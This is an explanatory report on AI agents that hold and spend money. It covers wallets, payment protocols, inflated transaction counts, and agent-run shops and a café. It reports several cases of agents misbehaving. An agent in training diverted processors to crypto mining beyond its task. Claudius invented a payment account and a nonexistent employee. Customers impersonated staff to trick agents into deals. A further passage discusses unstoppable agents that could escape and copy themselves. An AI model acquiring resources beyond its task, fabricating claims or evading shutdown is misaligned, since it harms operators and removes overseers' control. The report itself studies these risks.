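# AI agents that earn and control their own money

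## What it means for an AI agent to have its own money

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal. The model produces an instruction, such as a web search, an email or a line of code. The software around the model, called the scaffold, carries out the instruction and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. The scaffold also includes the agent's prompts, memory and procedures. The operator is the person or company that sets up the agent and can normally switch it off.

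Some agents now handle money as part of their work. One ran a small office shop in an experiment that the AI developer Anthropic describes in *Project Vend*. A chatbot called Truth Terminal has a cryptocurrency wallet, which is software that holds the secret keys needed to spend cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes a growing number of such tools, as well as products that let agents shop for consumers through ordinary bank accounts and card networks.

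The phrase "their own money" covers quite different arrangements among these agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, defines an "autonomous financial agent" as a system that keeps assets or means of payment over time, plans and makes transactions itself, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges and payment networks. The definition is deliberately broad enough to cover a cryptocurrency wallet, an account that a company holds for the agent, and a borrowed payment credential. That is reasonable for studying security, since an attacker can drain any of them, but too coarse for judging whether an agent could support itself and grow on what it earns.

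### Four senses of "its own money"

In an invented example, an agent translates menus for restaurants at $20 each. Ines, its operator, gives it a company card with a limit of $200 a month for stock photographs and printing. The card only gives the agent permission to spend a budget. The bank holds the money, Ines can cancel the card in a minute, customers pay into her account, and she covers the computing bill whether or not the translations sell. *AESP* (2026), a proposal for a payment protocol that keeps humans in charge, describes agents of this type as extensions of a particular person who is legally responsible for them, and contrasts them with agents that hold their own wallets.

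An agent that holds a wallet can have custody of the funds in it, meaning the practical ability to move them without anyone else's consent. Suppose Ines changes the set-up so that restaurants pay in cryptocurrency, into a wallet whose only key is stored where only the agent's software can read it. She instructs the agent to spend nothing and to forward the whole balance to her every Friday. The agent has no permission to spend the money, but until Friday nobody else can move it. If the agent bought something on Thursday, Ines could not reverse the payment. She might have been able to with a bank account, because banks can halt transactions and freeze accounts. On a blockchain, the shared ledger that records cryptocurrency payments, generally nobody can do this, although Marino and Juels note that companies that keep keys for customers remain a point of control. If Ines had kept a copy of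 the key, the agent's custody would depend on her leaving the wallet alone.

A claim on the profit is a rule, in a contract, in code or only in a promise, that reserves part of the earnings for the agent's later use. In a good month the menu agent sells 100 menus for a total of $2,000. Computing, fees and printing cost $800, which leaves a profit of $1,200. Ines has promised to reserve a quarter of that, $300, for the agent's future expenses, and she puts it in her own savings account. The agent cannot move or spend the $300. Its retention rate, meaning the share of its profit that it keeps for later use instead of paying out to its operator or anyone else, is nominally 25 per cent, but the actual rate depends on how much of the promise Ines keeps.

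Finally, an agent can depend on money to keep running. Ines could hold all the keys, allow no spending and promise nothing, but install a script that shuts down the server after any month when revenue falls short of costs. The menu agent would then depend for its survival on money that it does not control, much as a branch of a restaurant chain does.

An agent is self-funding when its revenue covers all its running costs, which is different from depending on that revenue to keep running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for self-funding as E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and C is the total cost of running it over the same period: calls to the language model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts. The menu agent meets this condition in its good month, with $1,200 to spare. If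 Ines meant to keep it running even at a loss, it would still be self-funding that month, but it would not depend on the money. An agent a week from shutdown for lack of revenue depends on the money but is not self-funding.

An agent could have permission, custody, a claim and enough revenue and still not be independent of its operator. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list the contrary belief as a common misconception in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how the two technologies fit together. According to the survey, a wallet lets an agent trade and pay without a human approving each step, but it does not make the agent any harder to shut down, because the operator can still switch off the model or the servers. Qu and colleagues, who take the prospect of independent agents more seriously than most, agree that an agent tied to one host stops when the host shuts it down, whatever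 its balance.

### Acquisitiveness, earning skill and obedience

Unlike the four senses, which describe an arrangement around an agent, acquisitiveness describes the agent's behaviour. It is a disposition to gain and keep more resources than the assigned task needs, and the term does not imply that the agent feels greed. Across many situations, an acquisitive agent would keep collecting money, computing power or accounts that its task did not require, and would tend to keep them when it could return them.

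Skill at earning can look much like acquisitiveness in the accounts. A menu agent that clears $1,200 a month, forwards all of it on Friday and stops taking orders when Ines tells it to is skilled but not acquisitive. Another version might be acquisitive but bad at business, hiding part of the balance from her, repeatedly asking for a bigger budget and losing all the money on bad trades.

Obedience is harder to tell apart from acquisitiveness, because operators often tell agents to make money. The shopkeeping agent in Project Vend had an instruction to "generate profits", so its pursuit of profit is no evidence of acquisitiveness. It also wasn't very good at making a profit, and sold some of its stock for less than it had paid. Marino and Juels imagine a worse case, in which an operator tells an agent to grow its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit and the agent launches a pyramid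 scheme. The scheme is ruthless, but because the operator asked for growth without limit, the agent might launch it even if it had no disposition to accumulate money without the instruction.

Acquisitiveness is hard to measure in an agent told to make as much money as possible. No sum exceeds what that task needs, so a large balance isn't evidence of it. To test for it, an observer would have to change the instruction. Ines could tell the agent that $500 is enough, or that the business closes on Friday and the balance comes back to her, and then see whether it stops collecting money.

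Agents do sometimes acquire resources without being asked. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by Alibaba researchers, describes an agent in training that diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency, though its prompts had not requested this and its tasks did not require it. This fits the "beyond the task" half of the definition better than any shopkeeping experiment could. It is much weaker evidence of a disposition, which would have to appear across many settings, not just in one training set-up.

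### The instrumental case for acquiring resources

An AI agent may try to acquire money even if nobody has trained or asked it to, because money is useful for almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a robot whose only purpose is to play chess would, without special precautions, try to acquire resources with no regard for anyone else's safety. More computing power would improve its play, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalises the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims help achieve a wide range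 of final goals in a wide range of situations. These aims include self-preservation and acquiring resources. Even an agent with a modest goal may not stop once it has achieved it. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check the count again and again, as long as this sacrificed nothing that mattered to it and it had no better use for its effort.

The proviso about cost matters a good deal for agents in a market. Bostrom allows that acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to do it, or for agents that compete with others of similar power. The menu agent is in both positions, because it has to pay for language model calls to earn each extra dollar, and other agents sell menus too.

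Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also challenges the thesis directly, using decision theory to ask what a rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random. Gallow finds that the agent would have some bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its present desires, but concludes that the odds of it choosing to acquire resources are no better than even. One reply is that people save money to be better placed later, and that a model with no action like saving cannot test whether saving is useful. This reply seems right, but it defends only the claim that money is useful, and leaves open how much an agent would try to collect.

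The argument also assumes an intelligent system as Omohundro (2009) defines it in *AGI-08 Talk*, one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A language model trained largely to follow instructions may fit that definition poorly, and the argument becomes stronger only as the fit improves. Anthropic is accordingly cautious in its account of the shop, writing that in the longer term, more intelligent and autonomous AIs "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight".

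### From earnings to copies

The instrumental argument is about what an agent would choose to do. A market might also produce acquisitive agents without any agent reasoning that money is useful, because agents that happen to keep and reinvest their earnings could become more numerous than agents that do not.

At present, people usually decide whether a successful agent is kept or copied. If the menu agent does well, Ines decides whether to run a second copy. The company that developed the underlying language model decides which models to keep selling and how to train the next one, and restaurants decide whether to use the agent again. All of them care about profit or price, but they can also consider honesty, the risk of a scandal, and whether the agent follows instructions. If an agent held money back from Ines, she would probably replace it.

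Now suppose that the agent keeps its revenue and pays for its own computing. Two menu agents are equally good at the work, and each makes a profit of $1,200 a month. Another copy costs $6,000, including enough money to cover its first months. One agent sends all its profit to Ines, who decides whether to start a copy. The other keeps its profit and can pay for a copy after five months. Restaurants still choose whose menus to buy, but nobody has chosen that the agent that keeps its money should multiply, and its advantage over the other agent doesn't come from skill.

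The question, then, is whether agents that keep their revenue would let markets reward acquisitiveness directly, without a developer or customer choosing it. For that to happen, four links have to hold together:

- The agent must hold money, in the sense of custody, securely enough that an operator, a bank or a hosting company cannot take it back at will.
- It must earn more than it costs to run, computing included, and go on doing so.
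- It must keep a substantial part of the profit, which means a retention rate well above zero.
- It must be able to turn that money into more agents like itself.

If an agent fails at any one of them, a human must again make a decision before the agent can use its earnings to spread. On earning, Qu and colleagues argue that self-sustaining agents are a near-term possibility, but in April 2026 they found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions.

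Letting an agent keep its profit conflicts with the interests of whoever builds it. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that copies itself. In the first, each copy keeps all its revenue in its own wallet. In the second, all the copies share a wallet with the developer, who can stop them from multiplying by withdrawing the funds. In the third, each copy has a private wallet but pays the developer part of its surplus above a threshold, as a sort of tax. They expect the second and third arrangements to come first because the developer makes money from them. If they are right, early agents of this kind would keep only part of what they earn.

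The words "like itself" in the last link also require copies to share the original agent's disposition. An agent that rents its language model from a developer can copy its scaffold, notes and keys, but not the model. Much of its behaviour comes from that model, which the developer can retrain or withdraw. Copies would spread an acquisitive disposition only if it lay in the scaffold or the agent ran a model that it could copy too.

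The sections that follow take these links in turn, beginning with how an agent holds and pays out money and who can block it.

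## How an agent holds and pays money, and who can block it

An agent cannot open a bank account for itself, because a bank has to know who its customer is. Marino and Juels note that US rules require financial institutions to identify their customers and use that knowledge to halt transactions with dangerous ones. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, lists the usual documents: a passport or social security number for a person, and legal registration and a tax number for a business that wants to take card payments. Software has none of these, so any bank account or card an agent uses belongs to a person or a company.

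A cryptocurrency wallet has no such check. To create one, software generates two linked numbers, a public key and a private key. The public key yields an address to which anyone can send money. The private key is used to put a digital signature on an instruction to pay, and the computers that maintain the blockchain check that signature against the public key. This check doesn't show whether a person, a company or a program signed. A copy of the private key works as well as the original, so anyone who has the key or can get payments signed with it controls the wallet.

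Xu wants agents to become economic peers of humans, and thinks a key pair would let them operate without a human sponsor. But Xu accepts that, for now, everything an agent does ultimately depends on a human who holds the legal identity, bank account or keys.

### Four ways to hold the money

Most arrangements in use are versions of the four below, and many products combine two of them.

| Arrangement | Who can move the money | Who can cap spending | Who can freeze or stop it |
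|---|---|---|---|
| Company card in the operator's name | The agent, up to the limit, and the operator | The operator and the bank | The operator, the bank and the card network |
| Wallet whose key the operator holds | The operator, who signs what the agent proposes | The operator | The operator, by not signing; the issuer, if the money is a stablecoin |
| Wallet with programmed limits | The agent within the limits, and whoever controls the wallet | Whoever can change the limits | Whoever can withdraw the agent's permission; the stablecoin issuer |
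| Key in protected hardware | Whoever the program inside the hardware obeys | Whoever can set that program's rules | Whoever runs the hardware, by switching it off; the stablecoin issuer |

The card gives the operator the most protection but works poorly for small purchases. According to Xu, a typical payment processor charges at least 30 cents plus a percentage, so the fee on a 2-cent purchase would be more than 15 times the price.

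If the operator holds the key and approves each payment, the agent never has custody, but the approvals take time. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* (2026) points out that approving a tiny payment by hand can cost more than the payment itself. Operators usually avoid this by programming limits. Ines, the operator of the menu-translating agent, could let it spend up to 50 cents at a time and $5 a day without asking her. Allen and colleagues recommend such caps for agents that use blockchains, along with "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions when it suddenly spends faster than usual. They reason that a bad reputation comes too late to prevent the harm.

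Protected hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer chip that runs a program in isolation, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read the program's secrets or alter what it does. The protection depends on the manufacturer being honest and the chip having no flaws. Although the hardware restricts who can copy the key, Ines still controls the money if the program signs whatever she approves. Marino and Juels also describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a toolkit for building crypto agents, and Oasis, a blockchain network, that lets developers run the agent itself inside such hardware. If that agent held the only key and took no orders about money from its operator, it would have custody in the full sense.

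### The wallets that companies sell

Commercial agent wallets mostly fall well short of giving an agent full control of its money. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, launched one on 11 February 2026. In the launch post, *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) promise agents "the ability to hold and manage money independently". But Coinbase keeps the private key in protected hardware on its own infrastructure, where neither the agent's prompt nor its language model can reach it. The user can cap the agent's spending per session and per transaction, and Coinbase's software automatically blocks payments that it rates as high-risk.

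*CDP Agentic Wallet*, from the documentation for Coinbase's blockchain, Base, describes a wallet that the user signs in to with a one-time code sent by email. The agent can then add funds, send them, trade tokens, find and pay for online services, and set up a service that charges other agents. Reppel and Nickerson call this "true self-custody", but it is the user who has custody. The agent does not, because it has no key and a company can refuse its payments.

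Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, tells the user in *Agent Wallets* that "You retain custody" and describes a key split into two shares, neither of which the agent sees. Signing requires both shares, so Circle cannot move the funds alone. If Circle keeps one share, as this implies, the user cannot move the funds without Circle either. The user sets the spending policy, and Circle checks every transfer against sanctions lists before it goes to the blockchain.

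Coinbase's next launch moved further away from giving the agent a separate wallet. In May, Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) reported on Base MCP, which connects an agent to a user's existing account on Base. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic launched in 2024 for linking AI systems to outside tools. Coinbase contrasted the product with "siloed agentic wallets", since the user's trades and history stay in one place whether the user or the agent makes the trades. This is convenient for the user, but the agent has no money of its own and can only use the user's money with permission.

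### An x402 payment, step by step

Many of these wallets pay through x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after the status code "402 Payment Required", which the web's engineers reserved in 1997 so that browsers could one day pay for pages. Suppose the menu agent can't translate the name of a fish, and an online culinary dictionary charges 2 cents an entry.

1. The agent requests the entry from the dictionary's server, much as a browser requests a web page.
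2. The server withholds the entry and returns code 402 with the price, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer 2 cents in USDC to that address, provided its limits allow this, and the agent sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that submits signed payments to the blockchain and covers the network fee, relays the authorisation. The 2 cents go to the seller, and the server delivers the entry.

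The agent buys from the dictionary without opening an account or getting a human's approval. Companies besides Coinbase are also building on x402. ForkLog reported that in February 2026 the payment company Stripe previewed a tool that lets developers use x402 to charge agents in USDC.

Low fees are only part of the reason such payments may now work. Allen and colleagues point out that earlier cryptocurrencies had already cut the cost of small transactions, but people still didn't make them because deciding whether an article is worth 3 cents is too much trouble. An agent can decide immediately, under a policy its user set in advance.

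Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, starts with the user's authorisation, such as Ines approving up to $40 for 200 sheets of menu card. *SoK* describes the protocol's central element as a "payment intent", a machine-readable description of the desired outcome that agents can negotiate over before they commit to a deal. The money can then move by card or stablecoin, so AP2 and x402 do different jobs and could work together. The x402 signature proves to the dictionary that the right key approved 2 cents, but not that Ines wanted the entry. AP2 is meant to prove what the user wanted, which matters most when a purchase goes wrong and someone has to be held responsible.

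AP2 had seen much less use by early 2026, when *SoK* classed it as a proposal without a widely adopted implementation. The survey rated a third system, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, as the most mature of those it compared. That protocol lets an agent set aside a deposit and sign small vouchers against it as it uses a service, so not every payment has to go through the blockchain separately. Its early use was small. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on a study with the data company Artemis, reports about $25,000 across 115,000 transactions in the first weeks after the protocol's launch in March 2026.

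### Fifty million transactions

Reppel and Nickerson wrote in February 2026 that x402 was "already battle-tested with over 50M transactions", and Coinbase repeated the number on its *Agentic Wallets* product page. Neither page explains how Coinbase counted the transactions. Coinbase also has an interest in a high count, since it started x402 and runs the protocol's largest facilitator.

The number is believable as a raw count, and even low. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments, 64.3 million of them in November 2025. Coinbase's facilitator relayed 64 per cent of them. The payments totalled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

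To estimate how much of this was trade, Ling and colleagues traced where the paying wallets got their funds and where the receiving wallets sent what they received. They grouped wallets that appeared to belong together, then sorted each payment by whether it left its group.

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
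| Internal: payer and payee belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the payee is outside any group that includes the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets account for most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. An operator named lnpay funded 337 wallets that made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's own collecting address. That address received $415,765 and sent 98 per cent of it back to the original funder. This cost lnpay less than $7,000.

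It was cheap because facilitators paid the network fees, which Ling and colleagues put at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. There was also a motive, since public rankings order services by number of transactions, and promoters of some crypto tokens cite those numbers. When the largest facilitator began charging per payment on 1 January 2026, the count began its longest steep fall, although some of the large operators were also winding down that month.

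How much was genuine remains very uncertain. Only $187,861, less than half of one per cent of the value, can be shown to have gone from apparently independent payers to services in Coinbase's public catalogue. At the other extreme, $20.3 million can't be proven fictitious. Some of the internal payments may be a company's bookkeeping for real customers, and some payees outside the catalogue may be real businesses. The blockchain also doesn't record whether a payer was an AI agent. The study therefore shows that the number of transactions doesn't measure how much agents buy, but it doesn't establish that x402 is a sham.

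Other counts also show that much of the traffic was artificial, but they differ on how much. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that Artemis classed an average of 64 per cent of x402 transactions as "gamed" over the three months to 7 February 2026, just before Coinbase's announcement. Artemis keeps its method secret so that nobody can design around it, so outsiders cannot check it. After removing wash trading and tests, Visa and Artemis count 109.6 million transactions up to 21 April 2026, worth $15.0 million in total. That is about 14 cents each, although Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent.

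The monthly value of payments fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate. The number of payments recovered over the spring, reaching 2.89 million in May. CryptoSlate's figures are much smaller than Ling's and may come from a stricter filter.

The newest totals come from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports its count for Base up to the end of September 2026. Across all blockchains, Chainalysis counts more than 165 million payments, worth over $50 million, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). Ling and colleagues had counted 186 million on just two blockchains, Base and Solana, by late June, so the two counts must use different rules, and the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

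Chainalysis reports that 87 per cent of payments on Base were between a hundredth of a cent and 10 cents, and that the largest category was calls to language models. So some software does pay for its own language model calls this way, but that doesn't show that it earned the money, and sellers' incomes are low. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 services for sale on Base in Coinbase's catalogue, but these used just 811 receiving addresses. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median lifetime income was $3.96. That would not cover the menu agent's costs of $800 a month.

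### What a wallet does not change

Coinbase advertises its wallets as a way to give agents autonomy, but Allen and colleagues object that the word has two meanings and that a wallet provides neither. In AI research, an autonomous system acts on what it perceives and learns instead of only following fixed rules, which they call *intelligence autonomy*. Blockchain developers call a program autonomous if outsiders cannot easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down, which is *execution autonomy*. Today's agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but may have no execution autonomy.

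Giving the menu agent a wallet does not improve its translations or make it harder for Ines to switch off. The wallet only lets the agent pay automatically, which does not require a blockchain, because agents already use ordinary financial systems through software. Allen and colleagues accept the narrower claim that blockchains treat an agent's payment the same as a person's, which is useful where someone might otherwise block the payment.

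The objection is right about wallets, but switching an agent off doesn't necessarily get the money back. If the only key to the menu agent's wallet is on the server and Ines wipes the server, she stops the agent but loses the balance. An operator who also wants to recover the money has to arrange for that in advance, by keeping a key or choosing a wallet that she can reopen.

Allen and colleagues worry about agents that would have execution autonomy, which they call "unstoppable autonomous agents". Someone might deploy one deliberately, perhaps maliciously, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its restricted environment and copy itself. Even an agent without malicious aims could do damage, because training rewards often reflect the developer's intentions imperfectly, and an agent that pursues the wrong objective does more harm if nobody can interrupt it. Decentralised infrastructure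 adds to the danger because there may be no single party with the authority or ability to intervene.

This is a concern about the future. In the tests the survey cites, AI models could make a working copy of themselves on the same machine, but could not complete the whole process of copying themselves onto outside infrastructure. Allen and colleagues consider it an open research question how to detect and stop such an agent.

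### Who can still cut an agent off

For the agents in use now, several companies besides the operator can stop either the agent or its money.

- **The model provider.** An agent that rents its language model has to call the provider at every step, and can do nothing further once the provider refuses.
- **The host.** The company that owns the servers can shut them down. This applies equally to agents built to pay their own way, such as those that run on Automaton, a system for agents that must cover their own computing bills.
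- **The wallet company.** Coinbase and Circle both screen payments and can decline to process them.
- **The stablecoin issuer.** Circle and Tether, the two best-known issuers of dollar stablecoins, can freeze tokens wherever they are, and have done so in response to sanctions requests.
- **The exchange.** Turning cryptocurrency into money in a bank account usually means going through a business that has to identify its customers. Allen and colleagues note that regulators have concentrated on these businesses since 2013, when the US Treasury's financial crimes agency exempted ordinary users of virtual currency from the rules for money transmitters but not the exchanges.

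The provider and the host can stop the agent but have no control over its balance. The issuer and the exchange can block the money, though the agent keeps running. All four must first identify the agent or address to act against. Marino and Juels stress that this can be hard because a blockchain address carries no name and an agent's payment can look just like a person's.

When a wallet's only key is inside an agent's own protected program, the issuer's power to freeze money matters most, because it is the only power on the list that can block money already in the wallet. Payments through x402 are usually in USDC, so an agent that receives them tends to hold money that Circle, the issuer of USDC, can freeze, whoever has the key.

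## AI agents put in charge of real shops and a café

A typical x402 seller had earned $3.96, but nobody knows how many of the buyers in that market were real. Businesses with human customers show more clearly what an agent can earn. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, puts AI agents in charge of such businesses and observes the results. In 2025 it had agents run vending machines in company offices, including one in Anthropic's, and in April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both run by agents.

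In all of these businesses, the agent chooses the stock and sets the prices, and people do the physical work. According to Fortune (2026), Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told an audience of executives that agents do better when the business is simpler. He said they do better with the vending machines than with the shop and the café, which involve contractors, baristas and city regulators.

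### A fridge in Anthropic's office

The first phase of Project Vend ran for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, got an opening balance, an instruction to make a profit by stocking popular products, and a warning that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It could search the web, change prices, and talk on Slack with its customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not fit into its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time.

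Some of the business was staged. Claudius believed it was emailing wholesalers, but its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this clear to Claudius. Andon Labs employees also restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online in the United States. Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, and so missed a profit of about $85. An employee half-jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, which started a trend for metal cubes. Claudius quoted prices for them without finding out what they cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from its purchase of a large batch of cubes, which it later sold at a loss.

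Customers also persuaded Claudius to issue discount codes, then used them to get earlier quotes reduced. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25 per cent staff discount if 99 per cent of its customers were staff, Claudius praised the point and announced that it would abolish the codes, but within days it was offering them again. It raised a price because of high demand only once that month, on a citrus fruit that went from $2.50 to $2.95.

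For a while, Claudius also told customers to send payments to a made-up account on the payment app Venmo. On 31 March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

### Procedures and an AI chief executive

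In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item. It also had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Its prompt required it to look up a new product's price and delivery time before answering the customer, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Its price quotes rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

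Anthropic also put a second agent, named Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius as chief executive. Seymour Cash set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. In one message it told Claudius to "Build the empire" and reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, but it misstated the remaining gap by about $64.

After the chief executive, Seymour Cash, arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these give up the full price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it. Seymour Cash rejected more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, so Seymour Cash shared most of Claudius's blind spots. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the two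 had exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money despite its chief executive.

The fall in discounts wasn't entirely due to the chief executive either. Anthropic also improved the prompts, and its employees were getting tired of haggling. Because Anthropic kept changing the set-up, the trial shows that the new set-up worked better than the old one, but not how much each change contributed. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Some of the profit came from a third agent, Clothius, which designed custom T-shirts, stress balls and engraved tungsten cubes. The cubes became much easier to sell at a profit after people at Andon Labs bought a laser engraver on the agents' behalf.

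Claudius remained easy to fool. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius offered an employee who reported shoplifting a job as the shop's security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted and announced that an employee named Mihir now ran the company. Anthropic had to reinstate Seymour Cash.

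Anthropic also expanded the business, adding a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London. It did so because employees elsewhere felt left out, not because of Claudius's earnings. Anthropic concedes that Claudius could not yet reliably make a profit even on its most popular items.

### What the operator prevented

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Together they had taken in just over $14,000, an average of about $2,000 each. None had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff stepped in regularly.

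The losses would have been far larger if the agents had been able to complete every deal they made. One of them, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1, including $50 of store credit. One customer bought a thousand of these credits, getting $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Another customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost $493,345, against takings of $40. After someone questioned whether the happy hour made financial sense, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

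In another case, people set up Slack profiles identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to agree to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. They received no laptops, because a person had to approve the final purchase. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic similarly withheld a payment tool from Claudius so that it would always have to check with a human before buying. Reports on these businesses therefore describe the combined work of agents and human supervisors.

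By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had grown used to the shop and were testing it less, so the company gave a vending machine to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Reporters tried both the original set-up and the one with a chief executive, and found inventive ways to get things for free. Saporiti calls the result the failure of the "socialist" vending machine in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence*.

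Reporters looking for a story and engineers looking for flaws try harder to trick an AI shopkeeper than the public would. Andon Labs records several attempts a day on each of its machines and accepts that this makes the test somewhat less realistic. A vending machine in an ordinary office might give away much less. But an agent that controls money on the open internet would attract people with stronger motives than a free snack, so the hostile test is more informative about such agents.

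### Luna's shop in San Francisco

Andon Market opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave the premises and a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to SFist (2026), Luna's only instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna chose the stock, which included books, board games and candles. It also advertised for staff, interviewed them by phone and hired them, but failed to schedule anyone for the opening day. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* adds that Luna placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely.

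Andon Market's publicity presents Luna as the shop's owner, which overstates its legal position. The website calls the shop San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique" and signs a slogan "Luna, Owner". Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the shop, with a board of advisers at Andon Labs. A post in Luna's voice, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, gives a more useful account of who decides what. Luna had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed terms for selling artists' work and changed the staff's hours without a human approving the decisions first. When a checkout tool broke, Luna had to turn to the "Board". The post also says that if the store fails, the failure is Luna's. But according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon Labs signed the lease before Luna had any part in the project, so the company would still be responsible for the rent.

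The shop's finances are unclear. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) called Luna "reportedly profitable" at the end of April but gave no figures. The claim is hard to believe because the shop had opened that month and still had to recover its fitting-out costs.

Judging how well Luna's shop trades would require accounts that separate rent, wages, fittings and stock. The total Luna had spent from its $100,000 would not be enough, because it would combine last month's rent with the cost of candles that could still be sold.

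### Mona's café in Stockholm

The café opened in mid-April 2026 under Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. Mona works in cycles of roughly half an hour, reading its email, making decisions and then going dormant again. It sends the baristas instructions on Slack, often in the middle of the night.

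Mona found staff, suppliers and an internet connection, but had trouble with identity checks, which also keep software from opening bank accounts. Businesses in Sweden rely on BankID, a digital identity that belongs to a real person. *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal, describes how Mona chose companies that did not ask for BankID. It signed a three-year electricity contract with Vattenfall for this reason, without comparing prices. People had to handle the tasks that required BankID, such as registering the business and filing taxes.

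Mona ordered supplies that the café could not use or did not need. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and, when the staff objected, suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, as well as 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's context window, because once an old order has dropped out of it, Mona no longer has the information that it placed the order.

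Running the café took up outsiders' time, which does not appear in its accounts. Mona applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Andon Labs' account of emails headed "EMERGENCY" and objects to experiments that use up other people's time.

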